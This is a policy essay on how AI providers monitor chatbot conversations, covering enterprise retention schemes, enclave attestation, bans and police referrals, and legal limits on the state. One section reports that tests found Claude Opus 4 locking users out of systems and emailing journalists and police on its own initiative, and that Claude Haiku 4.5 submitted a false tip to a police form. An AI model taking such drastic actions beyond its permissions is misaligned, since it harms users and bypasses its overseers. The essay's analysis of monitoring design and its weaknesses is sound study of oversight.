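The exception in Private Retention suggests that someone could still decrypt the logs if a law required it. Safety Retention is closer to human-run surveillance of a named suspect, except that the company makes the decision itself and warns the suspect first. The warning is fair to innocent customers, but it also gives a guilty customer time to move elsewhere.

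Under Anthropic's answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic software run by the cloud service occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If the software detects a possible attack, it alerts the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot open the data.

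According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the alert is a "Safety Case" that lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The system also looks for signs of stolen credentials, which a company would usually want to know about anyway.

Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the safety records may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses, and that the customer's own staff cannot read their protected format directly. Anthropic may want to hide the reasoning from rivals who could use it to train their own models. The format complicates the claim that customers control their data, because a reviewer probably has to find the flagged conversation in the customer's ordinary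 logs instead. If the customer keeps no such logs, its staff may know that there is a problem without being able to see what it is.

| Arrangement | Who holds the data and keys | Who learns of a flag | Who can clear an error | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider; eligible customers can use their own keys | Anthropic, whose approved reviewers can read the content | Anthropic's reviewers | Longer storage after a flag or where the law requires it |
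| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | OpenAI, using evidence that the customer chooses to share | Images flagged as possible child abuse; OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI stores encrypted logs | OpenAI's automated systems, without routine human review | OpenAI, using evidence that the customer chooses to share | Human review if the law requires it; images flagged as possible child abuse |
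| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer gets a Safety Case; Anthropic gets an alert without the content | The customer's staff, who report back to Anthropic | Uploaded files, batch results and hosted agent sessions fall outside it |

By late November 2026 both systems were in use, but neither was generally available. Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November, though support for Microsoft's cloud was still to come. OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in September, but only a small group of companies had it and the company had given no date for a wider launch, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper on the system.

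### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Letting a company review its own users' flagged conversations works well if the wrongdoer is an outsider with a stolen password or an employee acting alone. The company wants to stop them, and its staff know things the provider does not, such as whether a client authorized a penetration test. They can clear a false positive without showing the conversation to anyone outside the company.

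Letting a customer's own security team review flagged conversations works badly if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the customer was a platform that used zero data retention to hide what its scientists were writing. A security team there would have reported each flag as a false alarm. Eligibility checks can keep out some such customers, but a state weapons programme could pass them by working through a respected institute.

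The provider can still see the pattern of alerts. If a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless accounts each month, a harmless customer with 1,000 accounts should produce about one alert a month. Twenty would be very unlikely if the errors were independent, and the provider could then ask for an explanation or stop the service. But a vaccine company's errors are not independent, because its staff all work on similar subjects, so the provider would have to compare it with other vaccine companies. A few plotters with three accounts might never produce enough alerts to stand out.

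A provider could accept the customer's own review of most flags and require outside review for the few most serious categories. The reviewer could be an independent firm bound by professional secrecy, with access only to the flagged transcripts. For a hospital or bank, this would be more intrusive than the present designs but less intrusive than the June policy. The eight financial institutions that helped shape Anthropic's system asked, among other things, "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. If a human may look only when the customer agrees, monitoring depends on the customer's honesty in the cases where it matters most.

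These designs protect a company's secrets from its supplier, but they also send the company's security team alerts about its own workers. An employee who asks a chatbot how to report illegal dumping might prefer that a reviewer at Anthropic see the question rather than a colleague. The alerts concern serious misuse, so this question should not trigger one, but if it did, the colleague could identify the employee and would have more reason than the reviewer to act on the alert. An employer that adopts such a system should therefore tell staff what it looks for and forbid managers to use the alerts for any other purpose.

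### Ordinary accounts

None of these protections covers people who use a chatbot through a personal account. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* confirms that the system excludes ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, which never had zero data retention. Anthropic's June policy changed nothing for personal accounts, because the company was already storing their conversations.

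People may also read these conversations for reasons unrelated to misuse. Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, drawing on reporting by 404 Media, describes outside contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers to improve later models. They see the conversation and a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can hint at where they live and what they have asked before. Software first removes personal details, but OpenAI admits that the software can miss some. This sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for business ones. Users can turn it off, but only for new conversations.

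Restricting who reads flagged conversations would still leave many individual users' conversations open to people who read them for training or quality control. A provider that justifies automated monitoring by saying that few people see anything should count those readers too.

Businesses got better terms because they could refuse to buy. Individuals have less bargaining power, even though their conversations may be more intimate. The business designs could not be used unchanged for private accounts, because people would be reviewing flags on themselves, but some features would carry over. A provider could encrypt personal conversations so that its staff cannot decrypt them alone, and allow access only if a conversation is flagged in a catastrophic category and a reviewer outside the company approves. It could also delete unflagged conversations sooner than it does now. The strongest objection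 is that consumer accounts are easy to open anonymously, so the provider knows less about who is using them and has more reason to want their content. That would justify keeping more information about users of the riskiest abilities, but hardly about everyone.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Software can analyse an encrypted conversation only after something decrypts it. The promise that staff can't see the text therefore depends on where it is decrypted and who controls the machine. Confidential computing is one way to make that promise harder to break. A processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and encrypts its memory so that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read it.

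A customer still needs to know what is running inside the enclave. Remote attestation gives a partial answer, in four steps:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded into the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified.
3. The customer's system checks the signature, and compares the hash with that of a version it has approved.
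4. If both match, the customer's system releases the key that decrypts the data, and only the enclave receives it.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes using the same process to protect the provider's property. The enclave decrypts the AI model inside protected memory, so the machine's owner cannot copy the model. A provider could in principle run a secret classifier on a customer's computer this way, without either side seeing what the other wants to hide. AI models also run on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those chips as well as the main processor.

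On 25 November 2026, OpenAI announced a trial of Private Inference, a more ambitious use of the method that is meant to keep prompts and responses hidden from OpenAI even while its model is answering. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes encrypted processing on isolated hardware whose security outsiders can check. But OpenAI has not disclosed how it built the system or which customers are testing it, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. If the system works as described, any monitoring that reads the content will have to happen inside the enclave too.

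Attestation proves that a genuine processor is running software with a particular fingerprint, but not that the software is safe. Customers also need someone they trust to read the source code and confirm that it produces that fingerprint. *OpenPcc* (2026) finds Google's Private AI Compute hard to verify because its code is closed and Google offers no copy of the finished program for inspection. The paper describes Anthropic's white paper on enclaves as a high-level overview without software that others could run.

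Even a short flag can reveal private information if the operator controls the monitoring rules. Suppose an enclave can report one of eight categories and one of four levels of severity. Each flag then has 32 possible values and carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. A 300-word message contains perhaps 1,800 bits, if English carries about one bit per character, so the operator cannot reconstruct the message from the flag. But a single bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question such as "Is this company planning to report us to a regulator?" If the operator can change the classifier's instructions without changing the fingerprint, it can ask a new question with every scan. The fingerprint therefore has to cover the rules and the classifier as well as the program that runs them, and somebody independent has to read the rules.

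This makes quick changes harder. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier within two months of launching Fable 5, and it may need to respond to a new jailbreak within hours. Each change alters the fingerprint, so customers would have to approve it before releasing their keys again. If they approve updates automatically, they lose most of the protection. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on these designs, lists software updates among their unsolved problems, along with appeals, incidents and whom people must trust. One compromise would let urgent changes take effect immediately but publish their fingerprints in a permanent log, so an independent reviewer could examine the changes afterwards.

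The hardware can fail too. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from processors with Intel's and AMD's protections. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an ordinary machine pass for a secure one. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which whoever runs the data centre has. Customers therefore have to trust the company that houses the machines, which in some arrangements is the provider they want to keep out.

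Even a perfect enclave would leave traces around the conversation. An introduction to OpenPCC, an open standard for private AI services, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, warns that the timing of requests, payment records and other metadata can expose users. OpenPCC's designers want to keep customers anonymous and store no prompts. This would protect a dissident very well, but it would also stop a provider from linking requests to one person, and so prevent the analysis across weeks and accounts for which Anthropic introduced retention.

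## Acting on a flag: refusals, bans and reports to the police

Whoever reviews a flag, at the provider or at the customer, must then decide how to respond. The table lists the possible responses roughly in order of severity. Each needs its own threshold, so the table gives the evidence each should require, along with a way for a wrongly flagged user to contest it.

| Response | Can the operator undo it? | Evidence it should need | How a user can contest it |
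| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing, or answering only in general terms | Yes, at once | A classifier's score | Rephrase the question, or report the mistake |
| Switching to a weaker model | Yes, if the user knows about it | A classifier's score | A visible notice with a way to report the mistake |
| Warning | Yes, if it leaves no permanent mark | A clear breach of a published rule | A reply that stays on the account's record |
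| Suspending the account | It ends by itself, but work stops meanwhile | Repeated breaches after a warning | Review by a person before the suspension ends |
| Banning the user | Partly, since the user may lose time and data | A person's reading of the conversation in context | Appeal to someone who did not make the decision |
| Telling a parent or employer | No | Signs of a danger that this parent or employer can reduce | A chance to explain first, unless delay is dangerous |
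| Telling the police | No | Specific evidence of a serious and credible threat, checked by two people | Notice afterwards, and a correction sent to the police |

### Responses within the service

A policy of refusing dangerous requests works only if the model follows it. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on the chat logs of Phoenix Ikner, whom Florida has charged with killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty. In the three hours before the attack, he asked ChatGPT eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings, and it answered them all in detail. Many of these questions would be ordinary from a gun owner or someone following the news, but they were much more alarming together and from a user who had spent a year writing about extremist violence and suicide.

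In a post on 30 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI is also restricting detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks for everyone. This avoids guessing at anyone's intent, but a historian of school shootings cannot get an exemption by explaining her work.

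Counting refusals is a poor way to judge a model. Tech Against Terrorism, a think tank, found that ChatGPT refused 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, against 80 per cent for other models, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. The gap is worrying, but a model can also respond safely with a general answer that lacks usable details, so a tester needs to check how ChatGPT answered the other 52 per cent.

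Switching someone to a weaker model does little harm if they know about it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety documentation revealed that some requests about advanced AI development were silently switched to a weaker model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company apologised within days and made the switch visible. Without a notice, a researcher might blame the stronger model for the weaker one's mistakes, and could not complain about a false positive. The notice does show attackers which wording set off the classifier, but so does an outright refusal.

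The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* describes the graded response that OpenAI has introduced for child sexual abuse material. Users who ask for it see a warning that points to specialist help and are suspended for 24 hours. OpenAI permanently bans those who ask repeatedly. It plans something similar for violence. ChatGPT would end chats in which a user fixates on hurting someone, and OpenAI would sometimes pause the account after several such chats. A short pause may help an impulsive person, but a careful plotter will learn from it to write less openly.

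Before a ban, trained staff should read the flagged material in context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that its staff do this. OpenAI allows appeals but gives no figures for them. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed against about 3.5 per cent of these bans, and roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. If every ban were as likely to be wrong as those that users appealed, about 1.2 million would be wrong. This estimate is probably far too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but some of them surely don't. Anthropic could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

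Individuals, like businesses, may have to give up some privacy to win an appeal. OpenAI estimates users' ages and gives those it thinks are under 18 a more restricted service. An adult it misjudges can correct this by proving their age through Persona, an outside company. Similarly, a banned biologist might have to reveal their employer or an unpublished project to get their account back.

Telling a parent or employer about a flag involves someone with power over the user. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's chats, but OpenAI may alert them to signs of acute distress, sharing only the information they need to help. Since July 2026 it has also told them when it closes the teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. These alerts can bring help without the police, unless the parent is the source of the danger. Before sending an alert, a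 reviewer should therefore check whether the teenager has described abuse at home. An employer can dismiss someone over a flag, so the employee should first see the flagged text and have a chance to respond.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

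O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February. After an automated system flagged the account, reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. After the killer's name became public, OpenAI found a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed, and reported it to the police.

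Accounts of the argument inside the company come mainly from people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some of them saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

No court has yet ruled on the claims in the lawsuits. Victims' families had filed seven suits by the time Mint summarised the Journal's reporting. They allege wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting. British Columbia sued in September. The province alleges that the killer used ChatGPT to plan the massacre, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. It wants OpenAI to pay for a new school and mental health services, and to publish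 the chat logs. OpenAI has confirmed that the account broke its rules on violence, but has not confirmed that it contained a plan for this attack.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. By then OpenAI had changed its criteria. Psychologists and other experts on behaviour now help with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer someone to the police who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

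She also wrote that work on the new criteria had begun several months before her letter, so part of the change may have come before the killings. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. An operator that lowers its threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one, which it can do only if it has kept those conversations.

The second account shows that when a provider bans someone it already considers alarming, it loses sight of them unless it can recognise them when they return. If reviewers seriously consider reporting a user to the police but decide against it, they could set a date to look at the case again and search for new accounts by that person in the meantime. This would be intrusive, so it should apply only to those few cases and end after a fixed period.

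### Reports that reached the police

In March 2026, Darren Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, wrote to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he was then arrested. He pleaded guilty in August to charges including written threats to kill and was sentenced to eight years' probation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

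The plea confirms that Zhou made threats, but not that he would have carried them out. Florida's law covers a written threat made in any way that lets another person view it. The conversation itself can therefore be the crime, so a conviction is weak evidence that the report prevented an attack. If a message to a chatbot counts only because a reviewer may read it, monitoring may also help turn a private remark into an offence.

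At least three conversations with Claude also reached the police in August and September 2026. In San Antonio, police arrested a 22-year-old man over questions he had asked Claude about shooting at a nearby primary school. The FBI had alerted the police, but press accounts do not establish whether Anthropic had told the FBI. Anthropic reported the other two conversations.

On Friday 14 August, a user in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic banned the account and told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and police had neither arrested nor charged him by early September. The delay of more than three days is hard to explain if reviewers thought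 the danger was imminent. If they thought it was not, they had time to look for evidence that he owned a rifle.

Anthropic refused to show the police his messages, citing its own policy, according to Boguslaw, a journalist at The American Prospect. This protected the rest of his conversations, but officers had to judge the threat from a summary written by the company whose chief executive he had threatened. A provider could instead hand over the threatening sentences with enough context and require a court order for anything else. It could also ask an outside reviewer to decide on threats against its own staff. Anthropic has reason to take these threats seriously. Days later, according to Brinsa, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

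The other report concerned a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. Early on Saturday 26 September she told Claude she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the following night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Prosecutors must now determine what she meant. She told investigators she used Claude as a diary, and reportedly denied intending an attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. She faces a felony charge, and a court has yet to decide whether she is guilty.

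Anthropic's privacy policy lets it disclose information if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. That would cover far more than mass shootings. As Brinsa complains, the company's policies describe what it may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or what evidence they need. CommentCaMarche's *C'est officiel : vos conversations avec ChatGPT sont espionnées par OpenAI* similarly criticizes OpenAI because it can report someone without a judge's approval, under criteria that only the company knows in full.

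Publishing detailed criteria would help plotters evade detection. A company could still publish the general test, the seniority of the people who apply it and the usual time between a flag and a report without revealing to plotters which words to avoid.

### Counting referrals

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. OpenAI reported over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of more than 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times the earlier figure. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure is unofficial and the two may not cover the same kinds of case. Growth in users could explain a small part of the rise, but OpenAI's changed criteria are probably the main cause.

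Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risk policy, discussed the newer figure at the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. The referrals concerned credible and imminent attack planning, according to HeadTopics' account of the hearing. But OpenAI's October post does not include a breakdown by country or the number of people the police visited, arrested, charged or found to be harmless. It links to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference.

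OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no count of police referrals either. It does list 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI therefore made more reports on its own initiative in three months than it received requests for content in the previous six months. Anthropic's published count of government requests also leaves out the company's own referrals.

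OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027. To be useful, it would need to include what happened after each referral, since readers can't judge from the total alone whether lowering the threshold was a good decision. Even average results could mislead, because the case for the lower threshold depends on the referrals it added. Suppose the old criteria produced 30 referrals a year, six of them about real attackers, and the new criteria produce 800, ten of them about real attackers. One in 80 referrals is then correct overall, but the change added 770 referrals and found only four more attackers, or about one for every 190 extra referrals.

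OpenAI would need the police to report back, and the police may not always want to. It could start by asking them for only one of a few standard results, such as "no concern", "offered help" or "charged", and nothing else about the person.

### Hindsight and needless visits

After an attack, people look back at the killer's flagged account, and seldom at the similar accounts whose owners hurt nobody. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable once we know it happened. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), three-quarters of the people who judged a flood risk in advance thought it too small to justify a precaution. Most of the people in another group, who were told that the flood had happened, judged the city negligent for not taking that precaution. Susan and Gary LaBine (1996) found the same bias in judgments of therapists.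 People were more likely to call a therapist negligent if they learned that the patient had become violent, even though the therapist had behaved the same way.

The OpenAI employees who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account made that judgement before the killings, but we are assessing it with hindsight. According to Mint's summary, staff met in the summer of 2025 and went through about ten cases to settle the criteria for reporting users. The investigations team wanted to report people far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. A team that recommends many reports will sometimes be right, so we would have to see all the people it wanted to report to know how good its judgement was.

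In one of the cases, a teenager in Texas role-played shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school, and ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours. OpenAI did not report him, and as far as its employees know, he has not attacked anyone. That is weak evidence that the decision was right, because even if one in 20 such teenagers went on to attack a school, most unreported cases would end without an attack.

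Lawsuits push the threshold down because a company bears more of the cost of a missed attack than of a needless police visit. The earlier rule for when to act takes the same form here, but with the company's own losses in place of everyone's. If L is its loss when it fails to report an attacker and V its loss when it reports an innocent person, it gains by reporting when:

q > V / (L + V)

Suppose a missed attack would cost an AI company $100 million and a needless police visit would cost it $10,000. To minimize its own expected losses, the company should report anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attacker. These figures are invented, but a needless visit costs the company little because the innocent person bears most of the harm. The company would have more reason to be careful if it had to publish its mistaken referrals or compensate the people affected.

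A report to the police can do serious harm. OpenAI itself pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family. In 2017 a police officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot Andrew Finch dead at his front door after a hoax caller reported a killing and hostages at his address. A provider's report, though not a hoax, can also send armed officers to an innocent person's home expecting violence. The report should therefore separate what the user wrote from what reviewers inferred, and include any sign that the user was joking, writing fiction or in distress.

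Too many reports also make it harder to act on good ones. A YouTube official told the Southport Inquiry that referring every case of hate speech would leave the police "inundated", according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The authorities can also fail when people do report someone, as they did with the Southport killer. People had referred him three times to Prevent, Britain's programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists, but Yan (2026) notes in *UK Inquiry Into Southport Mass Stabbing Addresses Role of Tech Platforms* that the referrals had no effective result. A fourth referral, from a chatbot company, would have helped only if somebody had followed it up.

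### The therapist's duty to warn

Therapists faced the same choice between confidentiality and safety long before chatbots. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a woman identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

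California later narrowed therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Zhou's messages about his ex-girlfriend would probably meet that test. The Texas teenager named possible victims, but a therapist would have to judge whether he was making a threat or describing a fantasy. The messages from the Tumbler Ridge account might not meet the test, because OpenAI has not said that the user identified anyone.

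In Canada, *Smith v Jones* (1999) concerned a man who told a psychiatrist that he planned to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in Vancouver. The Supreme Court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this, although legal privilege covered the conversation. The court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk was of serious harm or death, and whether it was imminent. OpenAI's old threshold was similar, since it also required a credible and imminent danger.

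A therapist has better evidence than a chatbot company. They know the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and can arrange more sessions or hospital treatment before calling the police. A reviewer at OpenAI usually sees only text from a stranger. A provider therefore has reason to require stronger evidence than a therapist would, or to find a way to ask questions first. For example, a crisis counsellor could offer to talk to a user whose messages are alarming but ambiguous. The user would have to know that the counsellor worked with the provider, because otherwise the offer would be deceptive.

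A duty to warn may also discourage people from seeking help. Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states over time and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is one study, and states that adopted such laws may have differed in other ways. But a chatbot can urge someone to call a crisis line only while that person still talks to it. Whether the law should require providers to report users is a separate question from whether they should do so voluntarily.

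### Models that report users themselves

A provider could remove the delay of human review by letting the model contact the authorities itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, showed that a model might try this without anyone designing it to. In tests, researchers gave Claude access to a command line, told it to take initiative, and presented it with fabricated evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* noted that this behaviour seemed to be confined to research, and that other companies' models could behave the same way.

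The best argument for letting a model report to outside authorities itself is that the wrongdoer may be the operator or a powerful customer. People inside such an organisation may ignore a flag because it implicates them, but a model that could contact a regulator would not need their permission. A model could also report a threat within seconds, at any hour.

A model cannot easily check whether what it reads is true, so someone could plant false documents to make it accuse a rival, much as attackers already hide instructions in emails. One flaw shared by every copy of the model could also produce thousands of false reports. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that a model might in principle be right to report severe wrongdoing without authorisation. But the company thinks that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and that society is not ready for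 such reports, so for now Claude should essentially rule them out.

A model can easily send the police false information, as an accident in July 2026 showed. Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions prohibited logging in or buying anything, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the mistake on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The model was not trying to report a user, but officers would find any anonymous tip from a model just as hard to judge.

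A safer design lets the model alert people at the provider, who decide whether to go further. Classifiers already do something close to this, and it keeps employees in the process who can object. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees' objections did not change the decision, but the public learned of the disagreement because people spoke to a journalist. If software alone had decided against a report, the public might have found only a score in a log, because no employee would have argued for reporting.

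### From shootings to catastrophic misuse

All these referrals concern ordinary violence, which people can often commit with what they already have. Someone with a gun needs little from a chatbot, so refusing to answer may not stop an attack, but a police officer or relative might. A person trying to make a biological weapon may need a capable model's help for months, so refusals, verified access and bans can prevent more of the harm in catastrophic cases, without anyone calling the police.

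Someone who is still designing a pathogen might be a year from using it, so a provider that reports only imminent threats could act too late. But without a requirement of imminence, a provider might have reported the scientists in Anthropic's chikungunya case, whose work could have led to a vaccine. Reviewers therefore need other evidence, such as a false identity, a laboratory that denies employing the user, or an attempt to buy materials that do not fit the stated purpose. If the evidence is ambiguous, they could ask the user to verify their institution before reporting them. This gives an innocent scientist a chance to explain, but it also warns a plotter, so reviewers should skip it when they already have strong evidence.

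A local police officer who visits a laboratory probably cannot tell a vaccine project from a weapons project. It would be better to send reports to a national body with biologists or cybersecurity specialists, which could make discreet enquiries before anyone visits the user. Companies also have to choose how quickly to ban accounts. In response to the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, Anthropic banned accounts gradually while working with the authorities. Banning every account at once might have stopped more break-ins, but it could also have shown the hackers what Anthropic knew before investigators had identified the victims.

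Serious cases should also be few enough to allow a more careful decision than a shooting threat does. In the earlier example of a service with ten million users, about 109 accounts remained after a second review with independent errors. A three-person panel spending two hours on each would need about 650 person-hours. One member could come from outside the company, and another could be assigned to argue that the user is innocent.

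## Limiting what the state may demand and use

A company can often read a user's messages when the police would need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, binds the government and anyone acting on its behalf. It would apply if the FBI scanned every ChatGPT conversation for plotters, but it usually does not apply when OpenAI scans them for its own reasons. A user's constitutional protection therefore depends on whether the company was working for the state, and on what officials do with the material they receive.

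### When a company acts for the state

In American law, a private search is one that someone outside government makes on their own initiative. In *United States v Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express staff opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look inside without a warrant because they would learn nothing that the staff had not already learned. The police may repeat a private search, but they need a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement to go beyond it.

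This rule does not apply if the company was acting as the state's agent, and a company can become one without a direct order. In *Skinner v Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed, but did not require, railway companies to give their workers certain drug tests. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that it wanted to share the results. The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable.

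If Congress ordered AI companies to search every conversation, defendants could argue that the companies had become state agents and ask judges to exclude the evidence. Compulsory monitoring could therefore make some plotters harder to convict. Congress avoided this problem in the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires providers to report such material when they learn of it but not to look for it. Courts have mostly treated providers' scanning as private, since companies have business reasons to keep the material off their services.

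Informal pressure is harder to assess. Osman (2026), in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*, reported on 25 February that Canadian ministers had demanded new safety protocols from OpenAI. In a letter dated the next day, the company described its looser criteria for reporting to the police, but said that work on them had begun months earlier. The Fourth Amendment does not bind Canada's government, but an American court facing similar facts would have to decide how far officials had caused the change. That would be easier if companies kept records of their meetings with officials.

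### The file-scanning cases

Three appeals court decisions show how the private-search rule works when software does the searching. In each, a provider compared files with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known child abuse images. Nobody at the provider opened the user's files before reporting them.

| Case | What the software matched | What someone opened without a warrant | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
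| *United States v Ackerman* (2016) | One of four images attached to an AOL email | The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children opened the email and all four images | This went beyond AOL's search, but a later ruling allowed the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith |
| *United States v Wilson* (2021) | Four images attached to emails in a Google account | The police viewed all four | This went beyond Google's search, and the court overturned the conviction |
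| *United States v Maher* (2024) | One file in a Google account | The police viewed it | This went beyond Google's search, but the conviction stood because the police had acted in good faith |

In *Ackerman*, the court treated the National Center as part of the government or its agent, although it is formally a private organisation. Opening the email could have revealed private correspondence, and AOL's software had matched only one of the attachments. The later cases also protected matched files. In *Wilson*, Google had told the police what category of image it had detected, but the officer learned much more by viewing the files. Two other federal appeals courts have let the police open matched files, reasoning that a match shows the file is identical to one someone at the company had already viewed.

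A classifier's flag reveals less about a conversation than a hash match reveals about a file. Courts that follow *Wilson* and *Maher* therefore have more reason to require a warrant before the police read a conversation that only software has examined. But if one of the provider's reviewers has already read it, the private-search rule probably lets the police read the same passages without a warrant. So although human review reduces false reports, it can weaken the user's protection against the state. A provider can limit this effect by having reviewers read no more than they need and sending the police only the passages that support the report.

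The good-faith exception weakens the protection in practice, since two of the three defendants won the argument about the search and still lost their cases. Excluding evidence also does nothing for an innocent person whose messages the police read but who is never prosecuted.

### Records that a company already holds

The police can also ask a company for records. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. If it covered chatbot conversations, the Constitution would not require a warrant for them.

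The Court refused to extend the doctrine in *Carpenter v United States* (2018), where police had ordered a phone company to hand over a week of a robbery suspect's location records. It called this a search because the records gave such a detailed picture of his life and because he had not really chosen to share them, as people can hardly avoid carrying a phone.

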